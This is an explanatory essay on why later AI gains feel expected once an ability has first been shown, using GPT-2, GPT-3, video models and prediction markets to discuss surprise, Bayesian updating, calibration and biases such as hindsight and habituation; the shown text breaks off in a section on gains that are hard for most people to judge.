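# Why AI progress feels expected once an ability has been shown: surprise, forecasting and calibration

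## What happens to expectations when a new AI ability is first shown

People who follow artificial intelligence tend to react most strongly the first time a system does something new in public. Later versions that do the same thing better often draw less surprise, even when the improvement is larger than the original step, and observers say they had expected it. They may be right, but they may also be misremembering what they expected, or the first demonstration may have raised their hopes too high. The difference matters to AI forecasters and policymakers because an improvement gives them reason to change their views only if they had not foreseen it.

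OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) make a good first case because researchers, journalists and peer reviewers left dated records of what they thought.

### The reception of GPT-2 and GPT-3

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text, and it can write by doing this repeatedly. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text only to predict the next word. It could continue almost any opening with coherent paragraphs. It could also summarise, translate and answer questions to some extent, though nobody had trained it for those tasks. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared misuse, and published a much smaller one.

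Press coverage emphasized the danger. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, reported in the *Independent* the next day that the software was so good its makers worried about it. Jeremy Howard, of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that every layperson he had spoken to reacted with "stunned amazement", while most academics in the field dismissed the model as nothing special. He granted that GPT-2 contained no real algorithmic advance and was mainly a larger version of a model the same team had published months before, but he thought the academics had missed what mattered. He argued that in the history of technology, the hard part is usually showing that a problem can be solved, and the engineering comes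 more easily afterwards.

GPT-3 arrived in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, which had roughly ten times as many as the original GPT. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) focused on what happens when a user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word. GPT-3 could often continue the pattern with no further training, an ability that researchers call few-shot learning. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes how GPT-3 was announced without a blog post or press campaign and met "remarkably little interest from researchers".

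Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) describes how opinion of GPT-3 changed over two years. At first researchers scoffed, because a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 seemed a colossal waste for moderate gains on standard tests. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) chose the title *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. Half a year later, people had spent months admiring samples from OpenAI's limited-access service, the GPT-3 paper had won a prize, and researchers were saying they had predicted it all along. By May 2022, people were disappointed with GPT-3 again, this time because the result seemed obvious: they thought anyone could have extrapolated that larger models would do better, and that the rest was only engineering.

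These three stages (dismissed, admired, obvious) come from a man arguing a case, and the record from 2020 is less orderly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) had four reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the published reviews, the first called the few-shot ability "in my opinion unforeseen" and recommended the paper for the best-paper award. The fourth found the improvements "not that surprising", since the model simply used more data, parameters and computing power, and complained about the media attention. The awards committee gave the paper one of three best-paper prizes and called its finding "a very surprising result" (NeurIPS, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2020 award recipients*, 2020).

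Opinions were split in the same way in early 2021. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, quotes a participant as saying that the growth of ability with model size "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". A month later, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) still used the phrase "surprising behavior" to describe GPT-3. So the stages overlapped, and the mix of opinions probably shifted over two years, with some people holding the third view from the start.

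Publicity also complicates the comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI announced GPT-2 with a warning that it was too risky to release, which was newsworthy in itself, and introduced GPT-3 with a long technical paper. Part of the difference in first reactions may reflect how the models were announced more than what they could do.

### What "priced in" means

A *first demonstration* is the first public showing that a kind of AI system can do a given thing. A *later gain* is any improvement in quality, reliability, range or cost after that. Whether GPT-3 was a first demonstration or a later gain depends on which ability is meant, and this explains some of the disagreement over whether it was news. Its fluent paragraphs were a later gain on GPT-2. Its ability to pick up a task from a few examples looks more like a first demonstration, though experts disagreed about that too. The second NeurIPS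 reviewer thought the approach was "not novel" because GPT-2 had used the same mechanism, whereas *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* describes the behaviour as mostly absent from GPT-2.

A *credence* is the probability that a person gives to a claim, and an *update* is a change in credence on new evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes forecasts of AI progress, commented under nostalgebraist's post that the GPT-3 paper had raised his credence that language models could be scaled up from perhaps 60% to 90%. It had also raised his credence that some form of transformative AI was within five years from about 20% to 30%. In odds, the first update goes from 3:2 to 9:1, a factor of six. By Bayes' rule, the ordinary rule for weighing evidence, he was treating the paper's results as six times as likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The second update is a factor of only about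 1.7, so he was treating the same paper as much weaker evidence for the second claim.

*Surprise* has two technical meanings, both distinct from the feeling. The first is how improbable an observation was under one's earlier beliefs, commonly measured as −log₂ p, where p is the probability one had given it. An event given a 50% probability scores one bit, and an event given 1% scores about 6.6 bits. The second is how much the observation changes one's beliefs. An observation can be very surprising in the first sense but not in the second. For example, any particular lottery draw is very improbable, but seeing it doesn't change anyone's view of lotteries.

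*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a calibrated person gives many events a 60% chance, about 60% of them happen. A single release can't show whether someone is calibrated, so GPT-3's success doesn't prove a 60% forecast right or wrong.

The term "priced in" comes from finance. Suppose investors expect a company to report a profit of £1 billion. The share price already reflects this, so a report of exactly £1 billion barely moves it. A report of £800 million may well make the price fall sharply, even though the profit is still large, because the price responds to the gap between the news and the expectation rather than to the size of the profit. Similarly, an AI development is priced in if a person's beliefs already reflected it before it happened. Even a huge gain can then rightly leave those beliefs unchanged.

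The same logic requires beliefs to have the *martingale property*, which means that a person's present credence must equal the average of their possible future credences, weighted by how likely each is. For example, someone might have a credence of 60% and think a good result and a bad result are equally likely. If they would rise to 90% after the good result, they must be prepared to fall to 30% after the bad one, because the average of 90 and 30 is 60. Anyone who expects the next release, on average, to make them more confident should be more confident today.

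The term "priced in" is borrowed from finance, where anybody can look up yesterday's share price. It fits AI less well, because most people who call an AI result priced in have left no comparable record of what they believed the day before.

### Whether, when and how reliably

A demonstration gives different amounts of evidence on at least three questions: whether a machine can do the task at all, when machines will do it well, and how often it will work.

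*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper on GPT-2, includes a news story the model wrote about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The caption notes that the story was the best of ten attempts, but one real success is enough to show that a next-word predictor can produce a page of coherent prose. Copying would have undermined that evidence, so the team checked how much of its test material also appeared in the training text. The overlap averaged 3.2% on common test sets and raised scores slightly but consistently.

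The model's reliability was much less impressive. OpenAI reported that getting a good sample took a few tries, that results were reasonable about half the time on topics common in the training text, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It answered 4.1% of the questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, and its summaries of news articles barely beat three sentences taken at random from the article. Radford and colleagues called its performance on such tasks without task-specific training "far from use-able" in practice. Outsiders could not easily check these results, because the version OpenAI published in February was only 8% of the size of the full one, according to MIT Technology Review. The amazed laypeople were mostly judging from samples OpenAI had chosen.

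OpenAI expected performance to rise with more computing power and data, but gave no dates. Howard estimated that a rival would need at least a couple of months and about $100,000 to build an equivalent of GPT-2. This gave people some indirect information about timing, because they knew the method and the likely cost. But the estimate was for a copy of GPT-2, so it was little help in predicting when a model would write well every time.

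After February 2019, a person could have been almost certain that machines would one day write good prose and still have had no idea whether it would take two years or twenty. That person would have learned a lot from the later models. A claim that some gain was already expected is incomplete unless it specifies which of the three questions it is about.

### Feeling unsurprised and having forecast it

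A recorded forecast is made before the event and is specific enough to be proved wrong, whereas people can feel unsurprised afterwards without having predicted anything. GPT-3 is a useful example because the record of earlier forecasts differs greatly from one aspect of it to another.

One quantity, *loss*, was forecast very well. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Earlier in 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had published a power law for loss, in which multiplying computing power by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. Brown and colleagues extended the curve to a hundred times more computing power and found at most a slight departure from it. Anyone who had trusted the published curve could fairly say they had expected GPT-3's loss.

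OpenAI's 2019 statement that abilities would improve with scale was a weaker forecast, since it gave the right direction but no amount. Kokotajlo still gave it some credit, reading GPT-3 as confirmation of a prediction made with GPT-2. There seems to have been even less forecasting of the specific new skills. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from its prompt "unpredicted", and Gwern, a firm believer in scale, admitted he had suspected that the curves were already starting to bend. The people who later called all of this an obvious extrapolation were right about the loss, but that doesn't show they had foreseen the new skills.

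*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think one had expected an outcome once it is known, can lead people to remember expecting an AI ability that they had not expected. *Habituation*, a weaker response to a repeated stimulus, could also leave people unimpressed by the tenth impressive model, even if they had no prior belief about it. Feelings can also run ahead of credences or lag behind them. Kokotajlo described his move from 60% to 90% as not much of a change, "but it's changed my gut", and wrote that until then he had not quite believed it deep down.

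### Two measures of progress

Judging whether reactions fit the gains in AI ability requires a measure of those gains that does not depend on anyone's reaction. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model completes the same tasks. The model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

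The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model. It estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that have no tests in common. Only differences between scores are meaningful, since the zero point is arbitrary.

### Three explanations

There are three possible explanations for why first demonstrations shock people and later gains do not. People may learn most of what there is to learn from the first demonstration, in which case they are right to be calm about later gains. Alternatively, later gains may also be informative, but observers have stopped noticing them. Or first demonstrations may make an ability look more complete than it is, so later gains only supply what people thought they had already seen.

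## The view that the first demonstration carries most of the news

Before a first demonstration, nobody can be sure that a machine will do the task at all. Once one has done it, a sensible observer expects later machines to do it better, and so learns little when they do. nostalgebraist made this argument about GPT-3 in late May 2020, just after OpenAI released the paper, and several readers disagreed in the comments.

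### GPT-3 as a bigger GPT-2

nostalgebraist knew these models well. He had written a good deal about transformers, the kind of neural network behind both GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he ran a bot with GPT-2 at its core. He thought GPT-2 was arguably "a fundamental advance" because it showed how much a transformer gains from being far larger, at a time when people did not know this. By 2020 they did know. GPT-3 had much the same design with many more parameters, which in his view made it "just a bigger GPT-2". Other groups had already built transformers with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and he thought any of those deserved the name GPT-3 as much, or as little, as OpenAI's new model.

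He also thought the paper focused on the wrong achievement. GPT-2 had impressed him because it did passably on standard language tests without being prepared for them, like a child prodigy. GPT-3 scored higher on the same kinds of test. nostalgebraist compared this to hearing that a ten-year-old maths prodigy hasn't proved any new theorems but can get full marks on a college entrance test in under ten minutes. He thought this counted for something, but not a great deal.

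One of nostalgebraist's smaller complaints illustrates the reasoning. To test arithmetic, OpenAI put 50 correct sums into the prompt before asking for a new one. He asked what the fiftieth sum could show that the first 49 had not, since hardly any sensible rule fits 49 ordinary additions and then fails on the next. People who follow AI are in much the same position after reading dozens of fluent samples, because another one is consistent with what they already believe and rules out very little.

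Kokotajlo replied that GPT-3 had confirmed the prediction made with GPT-2, that the same architecture would become more impressive and more general as it grew. nostalgebraist agreed that the result confirmed a familiar but untested prediction. They disagreed about how much the confirmation was worth, which depends on how sure a person was beforehand. Kokotajlo had already been fairly confident that larger transformers would do better, but he suspected an undiscovered catch. GPT-3 was evidence against such a catch, but someone who had never suspected one would have learned almost nothing from it.

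In a later review of his own post, nostalgebraist stood by most of his criticisms but withdrew one. He had treated it as settled that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, and had assumed that other researchers agreed. He still believed the claim, but admitted that he had been overconfident and that there had never been a consensus. He also conceded that it is valuable to know what happens when a model grows so much, even if nothing especially new happens. So GPT-3 was less expected than he had claimed, even among specialists.

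### Why expected results move beliefs so little

The martingale property makes the argument more precise. Write C₀ for someone's credence in a claim today and C₁ for their credence after the next piece of evidence. The rule is

E[C₁] = C₀,

where E means the average weighted by probability. It follows from elementary probability theory. For a claim H and a result R that may or may not occur,

P(H) = P(R) × P(H | R) + P(not R) × P(H | not R),

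where P(H | R) is the probability of H given that R occurs. The left-hand side is today's credence. The right-hand side is the average of the two credences the person might hold tomorrow.

A person can sometimes predict which way their credence will probably move, even though the expected change must be zero. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that a certain candidate has won an election, and she is about to open a newspaper that will settle the matter. She can be 99% sure that her credence is about to rise. However, it will rise by only one percentage point, and in the remaining 1% of cases it will fall by 99 points. The expected change is therefore 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

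Anyone who accepted nostalgebraist's argument in 2020 was in a similar position. They were nearly sure that the next, larger model would do better, and when it did, their confidence rose slightly. They could have predicted a long run of these small rises, and each would have been reasonable. They would have been far more surprised if a much larger model had done no better than the old one. On this account, later gains feel expected because observers did expect them, and their lack of surprise is not an error.

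By the same rule, the chance that a credence will ever grow to x times its present value is at most 1/x. For example, someone who gives a claim 5% today must think there is at most a 10% chance that they will ever give it 50%. If they resolved to stop looking at evidence once they reached 50%, their average final credence would still have to be 5%. If q is the probability that they reach 50%, those cases contribute at least q × 50% to the average, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero, so q can be at most 10%.

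Credence cannot exceed 100%, which helps explain why the shock comes early. If a first demonstration raises people's credence from 5% to 80%, that is a sixteenfold increase, and later successes can then raise it by at most a quarter of its new value.

### Measuring the news in bits

To compare a first demonstration with a later gain, one needs a measure of how much news each contains. The two technical meanings of surprise give two measures. The first, −log₂ P(R), is called *surprisal*. The second, *Bayesian surprise*, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

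D = Σ P(h | R) × log₂ [P(h | R) / P(h)],

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h that the person is considering. If the result changes nothing, each ratio is 1, each logarithm is zero and D is zero. Both measures come out in bits.

In an example with invented numbers, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a method scales, meaning that it keeps improving as developers apply more computing power and data. They think a first demonstration would succeed with probability 0.9 if the method scales and 0.05 if it doesn't. The probability of success is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. If the demonstration succeeds, the probability that the method scales rises to 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82%.

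The later gain had a probability of 0.9 if the method scales and 0.3 if it doesn't, since clever engineering can sometimes make up for a poor method. The same calculation gives the gain an overall probability of 0.79 and raises the credence that the method scales from 82% to 93%. The table also includes the two results that could have happened instead.

| Result | Credence before | Credence after | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
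|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration succeeds | 20% | 82% | 2.18 bits | 1.27 bits |
| First demonstration fails | 20% | 3% | 0.36 bits | 0.20 bits |
| Later gain appears | 82% | 93% | 0.34 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Later gain does not appear | 82% | 39% | 2.26 bits | 0.64 bits |

The successful first demonstration produces roughly sixteen times as much Bayesian surprise as the later gain. This is partly because the later gain is weaker evidence. It is three times as likely if the method scales as if it doesn't, whereas the first demonstration was eighteen times as likely. The order also matters, because the same evidence moves a person less when they are already mostly convinced. If the second result had been as strong as the first, with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.05, it would have raised the credence from 82% to 99%, for a Bayesian surprise of only 0.22 bits, about a sixth of what the first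 result produced.

The example supports the view less strongly if we compare how informative each test was expected to be before its outcome was known. Averaged over success and failure, the expected Bayesian surprise was 0.44 bits for the first demonstration and 0.20 bits for the later test, so the first was worth only a little more than twice as much. The gap in the table is large because both tests succeeded. The later test could have failed, and that would have been considerable news. Success on earlier tests is therefore not a good reason for a forecaster to skip later ones, even if the most likely result is unsurprising.

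Kokotajlo's figures for GPT-3 allow a rough check on a real case. His move from 60% to 90% on whether language models could be scaled up is a Bayesian surprise of 0.33 bits. That is well below the surprise from the first demonstration in the invented example, but about four times the surprise from the later gain. His move from 20% to 30% on transformative AI within five years is only 0.04 bits. For him, at least, GPT-3 was still useful evidence about whether scaling would continue to work, even though it was a bigger GPT-2. These are one man's rough numbers, given in a comment after he had read the paper, so they can't show how much other people should have learned from GPT-3.

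### Video since 2022

Gwern applied the same reasoning to video in May 2022, when he predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that video generation would be the next field AI mastered. Several quite different kinds of model had already generated some video, which persuaded him that the problem was expensive rather than intrinsically hard. He wrote that "morally, video is solved" and that the rest was engineering and scaling up, which he warned could take a long time.

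He was right that the existing approaches would go much further. In February 2024, OpenAI showed Sora, a model that generates video clips from written descriptions. In *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), a column on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sketched what he called the dumbest possible way to make a feature film with it. A language model would write a plot, expand it into an outline and then into a hundred one-minute scenes, and Sora would film each scene. Alexander didn't think this would work yet, because he doubted that Sora could produce sound or keep the actors and style consistent between scenes. But he thought the remaining problems called for incremental improvement rather than a breakthrough, much as Gwern had.

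The engineering has taken years. In April 2025, Google added its video model Veo 2 to its Gemini app. The Decoder's *Google adds AI video generation to Gemini app and Whisk experiment* reported that users could make clips of up to eight seconds at 720p, which is modest for modern television. The French technology site Numerama spent a morning testing the tool for *On a généré 10 vidéos avec Google Gemini* (2025) and found four or five of about twenty clips fairly convincing. One showed a very realistic newsreader in front of a garbled map, but it was silent because the tool could not produce sound.

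By November 2026, Google was selling a model called Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. According to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026), it makes clips of up to 15 seconds with lip-synced dialogue, keeps faces and clothing the same when the camera moves, and lets users enlarge the best results to 4K. It costs $0.07 per second of video. Google admits the model still has trouble with fast sports action and complex physics.

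Money has also been an obstacle. Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026) describes how OpenAI closed Sora's consumer app seven months after launching it. The app was reportedly using $15 million of computing power a day and had earned $1.4 million in total. Activant is an investment firm, so its paper is not a neutral source.

None of this contradicts Gwern, but his forecast would also have fit many other histories. "A long time" might have meant two years or fifteen. He ended the 2022 essay with a rule of thumb that most of what his readers were imagining would happen within 10 to 20 years, but most of it would not happen within two. He was confident about the outcome but deliberately loose about the timing, so an advertising agency or film studio that fully agreed with him in 2022 would still have had to watch each release to know when to change its plans.

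A prediction market gives some evidence of how much people still had to learn. In 2023, Alexander asked on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, whether an AI would be able to make a good full-length film from a prompt by early 2028. When OpenAI released Sora, the market rose from about 30% to about 40%. If traders had fully expected Sora, the price would not have moved. But the move is a Bayesian surprise of only 0.03 bits, which is very little for what Alexander called the big AI excitement of the month.

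At least one trader had good grounds for saying he was unsurprised. He held one of the larger bets against the film, and he wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that Sora was roughly in line with his expectations. He thought the pictures were very good, but that people and objects sank into the ground and disappeared, and characters' clothes and hair changed within simple scenes. His bet was on record before Sora appeared, while most people who say they expected a result have no such record. But the bet was about films in 2028, so it supports his claim about Sora only indirectly.

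The market has since lost that gain. It stood at 26% on Manifold in April 2026, and the data site Accrue listed it at 32% in June. Video models had improved a great deal since Sora's release, but traders thought the film was less likely than they had just after the release. The deadline probably explains much of the drop. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, interprets the question as requiring at least 90 minutes of video at a quality broadly comparable to a studio film. That would take 360 of Google's 15-second clips, which would all have to fit together. The clips would cost less than $400 at Google's price, so the price of raw footage is no longer the main difficulty.

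The fall shows that the later releases mattered for a question with a deadline. Traders who had learned from Sora that AI could make striking video still had to find out whether progress would be quick enough, and by 2026 they thought that somewhat less likely. The fall doesn't prove that they overreacted to Sora, since a reasonable probability estimate can also rise on good news and then sink as time runs out, and it takes many such movements to distinguish this from overreaction.

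### Unsurprised for want of a prediction

The commenter dxu raised an objection that applies to nearly everyone who calls a result obvious. dxu asked what nostalgebraist's experience would have led him to predict about a model with 175 billion parameters. If he would have had no clear prediction, dxu wrote, his review of the paper was hard to distinguish from hindsight bias.

nostalgebraist answered that he would have expected better text prediction, by simple extrapolation from the models with 1.5 to 17 billion parameters. He would also have expected better scores on other tasks, and a large remaining lead for models with extra training on each task, known as fine-tuning. All three are correct. But he gave them after reading the paper, and none came with a number. dxu replied that they amounted to the trivial prediction that "existing trends will persist to some (unknown) degree", and that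 the paper seemed unsurprising to him because he had expected nothing concrete that it could contradict.

This is a fair point about surprisal, because −log₂ P(R) requires a probability. Someone who gave GPT-3's actual scores a high probability beforehand had a low surprisal on seeing them, while someone who never thought about the scores had no defined surprisal, although both may feel equally calm.

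It was also hard to settle what the paper had found, because neither dxu nor nostalgebraist had written down beforehand what would count as a jump in ability. dxu listed tasks on which small models made little progress and the largest did much better. In basic arithmetic, scores stayed mostly flat up to 6.7 billion parameters and then climbed rapidly. dxu thought further growth might produce other abilities in the same way. nostalgebraist went back to the graphs and at first found this idea reasonable, but then decided that many of the supposed jumps were indistinguishable from noise.

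Nostalgebraist was more specific about several tests on which he thought GPT-3's few-shot scores had levelled off, leaving a gap to fine-tuned models that seemed unlikely to close. One was WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Another commenter later reported that Matt Brockman had closed half of the gap on WiC by rewording the prompt, without any fine-tuning. That was news to anyone who had shared nostalgebraist's expectation, and it came from the same model he had called mundane.

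Someone can expect a system to improve and still be surprised by how much it improves. Suppose that after a first demonstration someone is certain the next version will be more reliable, and thinks it equally likely to succeed 60%, 75%, 90% or 99% of the time. The new version succeeds 99% of the time. They already knew it would improve, but they have gone from four equally likely success rates to one, which is a Bayesian surprise of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. That is more than the 1.27 bits from the first demonstration in the earlier example.

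The two figures don't conflict, because the amount of news depends on which hypotheses one considers. A coarse question, such as whether a method scales, can never yield more news than a finer question that includes it, such as whether the method scales and how far. The 0.08 bits for the later gain are therefore a minimum, because they measure only what the person learned about a single yes-or-no claim and leave out anything they learned about speed, cost or reliability. The view that first demonstrations carry most of the news is strongest for claims about what is possible, and weakens as the questions become more detailed.

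### Large effects from small news

A gain that was fully expected, and so carries no news, can still change a great deal in practice. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right and, for simplicity, that errors at different steps are independent. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the whole job about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. Someone who had predicted this improvement exactly would not need to change their beliefs when it came, but might still have good reason to start using the system.

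Gwern made a similar distinction about self-driving cars in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He expected AI models to drive beautifully in simulation but predicted no major progress on the road, partly because cars need "extreme nines" of reliability, meaning success rates such as 99.999%. In a field like that, a first demonstration is worth little to a passenger, because almost all of the practical value comes from later gains in reliability.

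ChatGPT is a more striking case. Gwern had predicted in 2022 that the large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give ordinary users direct access to powerful models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. In his account, ChatGPT was a "somewhat improved" version of InstructGPT, an existing OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, with a more convenient web page. Yet its popularity panicked OpenAI's rivals, and Google merged its two AI laboratories to build a competitor. He wrote that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen this. Experts learned a lot from ChatGPT about how many people wanted to use a language model, though perhaps little about what such models could do.

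nostalgebraist accepted that small news and large effects can go together. In a later essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, he predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and also that people would make wonderful new things with them. Yet he had misjudged the practical side in 2020. In his own work, he found that a few days spent preparing training examples for a task gave better results than anything he could do without them, so he assumed that nobody would seriously use few-shot prompting. dxu had warned him in the comments that he was confusing how useful a result was with how informative it was. When OpenAI began offering GPT-3 as a service that customers controlled entirely through written prompts, nostalgebraist admitted, the release "blindsided" him.

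## The view that observers stop noticing real gains

nostalgebraist was calm about GPT-3 because he thought he had good reason to expect it. People can also be calm about a new model for reasons that have little to do with what they expected. They may have seen too many announcements, forgotten their earlier doubts, or raised their standards each time a machine met them. They may extend growth in a straight line when it is really speeding up, or be unable to judge the tasks on which the model has improved. In each case the gain is real, and the person watching fails to register it.

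From the outside, a shrug looks the same whatever caused it. These explanations are therefore only useful if they make different predictions.

### Habituation

Psychologists use habituation to study babies. A baby who keeps seeing the same picture looks at it for less and less time, but looks longer when the picture changes. The renewed interest shows that the baby wasn't simply tired.

If people habituate to AI, their reactions should depend much more on how often and how recently they have seen something similar than on the size of the gain. A new chatbot would get little reaction even if it were far better than the last one, while the first convincing video generator would still excite people. The people who follow AI most closely should react least, and some of the excitement should return after a long period with little AI news.

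Releases have become more frequent. GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days after OpenAI released it in March 2023. Seventeen more models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. But models that arrive every few weeks tend to improve less on their predecessors, which warrants a smaller reaction. To isolate habituation, a researcher would have to compare reactions to gains of the same size, some after a long gap and some in quick succession.

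A person can also be bored by a release and still update their beliefs about AI by the right amount. So habituation could explain why later gains feel expected, but it doesn't by itself explain why anyone would misjudge how fast AI is improving.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias affects people's beliefs, or at least their memory of them. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) reports three experiments on how people judge events once they know the outcome. *Hindsight bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes the best-known design. Five groups of students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. The experimenter told each of four groups that a different outcome had really happened, and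 gave the fifth group no outcome.

People who had heard an outcome rated it as more likely, even when it was false. They also changed their minds about which details in the account were relevant. Most didn't realise that knowing the outcome had influenced them, so when Fischhoff asked what they would have thought without knowing it, they overestimated how much they would have known.

Other researchers have had mixed success repeating this work. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failures and one success. One failure was a preregistered 2025 study by Seda and colleagues, which suggested that the original experiment replicates poorly. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the second of Fischhoff's experiments, which is the closest to the AI case because participants say what they think they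 would have known.

Hindsight bias could considerably reduce the surprise people remember. Suppose someone writes down a 40% chance that the next model will pass a certain test. It passes, and a month later they remember having said 70%. Their surprisal was 1.3 bits, but the remembered figure implies only 0.5. Researchers could detect this by collecting people's probabilities before a release and asking them to recall the figures afterwards. If hindsight bias is at work, the remembered figures should move towards whatever happened. After a failure, for example, people who expected success should remember having had doubts. Habituation alone should not change the remembered figures.

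Gwern's account of researchers scoffing at GPT-3 and later saying they had predicted it fits this pattern. But he didn't follow individuals, so the account doesn't establish the pattern: the people who scoffed may not be the ones who later claimed to have predicted it.

### The AI effect

People who work on AI have long complained that once a machine can do something, everyone decides it never required intelligence. Benoît Monin, a Stanford psychologist, and his doctoral student Erik Santoro noticed a similar defensiveness when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. People tended to turn the conversation to what AI still couldn't do. Monin and Santoro suspected that people felt their uniqueness was under threat.

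*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes how Santoro and Monin tested this. They listed ten traits that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as having a personality or a sense of humour. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division. About 800 others then read an article about either advances in AI or trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential than those who had read about trees did. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin report four such experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in all. They named the result the "AI effect".

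These experiments tested perceptions of AI directly, whereas the arguments from habituation, hindsight bias and straight-line extrapolation rely on general psychology. But the results support only half of the old complaint. Participants who read about AI gave more weight to traits that AI lacks. Santoro and Monin had expected people to downgrade the traits that machines now share, but they did not. Those who read about AI considered logic just as essential to being human as other participants did.

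The experiments also didn't measure surprise. A person could decide that love matters more than logic and still be astonished by a machine that proves theorems. All the participants read about AI before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Santoro and Monin ask whether people will become "inured" to AI advances, but comparing responses to one article about AI and one about trees can't show whether that will happen.

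If defensiveness makes later gains feel small, people should dismiss gains in abilities they associate with being human more readily than gains in price or speed. A less psychological explanation is that people change their standards because they have learned something. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post from the GPT-4 period, uses chess as an example. In the early days of computing, people assumed that a machine would need to master thinking to play chess, since the only known chess players could think. Only after programmers built decent chess programs using methods that had little to do with general intelligence could anyone see that chess had been a poor test. The post argues that GPT-4 likewise showed the Advanced Placement biology exam to be a poor test, since it could be passed with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of facts.

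On this reading, it is reasonable to be less impressed afterwards, because passing the exam was weaker evidence of reasoning than people had thought. We can tell learning from defensiveness by asking for the new standard in advance and seeing whether the person sticks to it. Second Thoughts offered such a standard. It said that a qualified person could plausibly do all the tasks language models were then mastering in a few minutes, without revision, and that longer, iterative work would probably be much harder for the models. METR estimated in August 2025 that the time horizon on software tasks had risen from about five minutes for GPT-4 to more than two hours for GPT-5. Software tasks are not the open-ended creative work that the post emphasized, but anyone who adopted its standard in 2023 should have counted the change as a substantial gain.

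### Extending growth in a straight line

People who continue an exponential series by intuition usually guess far too low because they add roughly the same amount at each step instead of multiplying. This tendency is called exponential-growth bias.

METR's figures show how large the error can be for AI. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives time horizons of nine seconds for GPT-3 and five minutes for GPT-4, which came out 34 months later, in March 2023. Someone who then extended that growth in a straight line for another 29 months would have predicted a horizon of about nine minutes. Assuming the same monthly percentage growth would have given about 100 minutes. GPT-5 came out after those 29 months with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, about 15 times the straight-line prediction.

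This bias makes people guess too low, and recorded forecasts of AI progress have often proved too low. But new models need not surprise an observer who keeps checking, because each error is small. Suppose that the horizon doubles every seven months and a new leading model appears every seven weeks, roughly the pace that METR and Epoch AI report. Each model's horizon is then about 17% longer than the last one's. Someone who predicts the next horizon by adding the previous increase again will be only about 2% too low, which nobody would notice.

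A person who follows every release can extrapolate badly and almost never feel surprised, because each new model lets them correct the error while it is still small. The error shows only when they forecast several years ahead. Someone who looked away for two years would be shocked. Exponential-growth bias therefore implies a distinct pattern, in which people's forecasts fall further short as the forecast period lengthens, even if the same people find each release unremarkable.

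### Gains that most people cannot judge

Journalist Garrison Lovely's TIME essay *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (2025) argues that AI was improving fastest at work that few people do. This could explain why observers miss real gains without assuming any quirk of memory or arithmetic. In June 2023, the best model scored barely above chance on the hardest set of "Google-proof" questions, which are PhD-level science questions designed so that a web search won't answer them. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first model to beat human experts in the relevant fields. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the score by another 10%.

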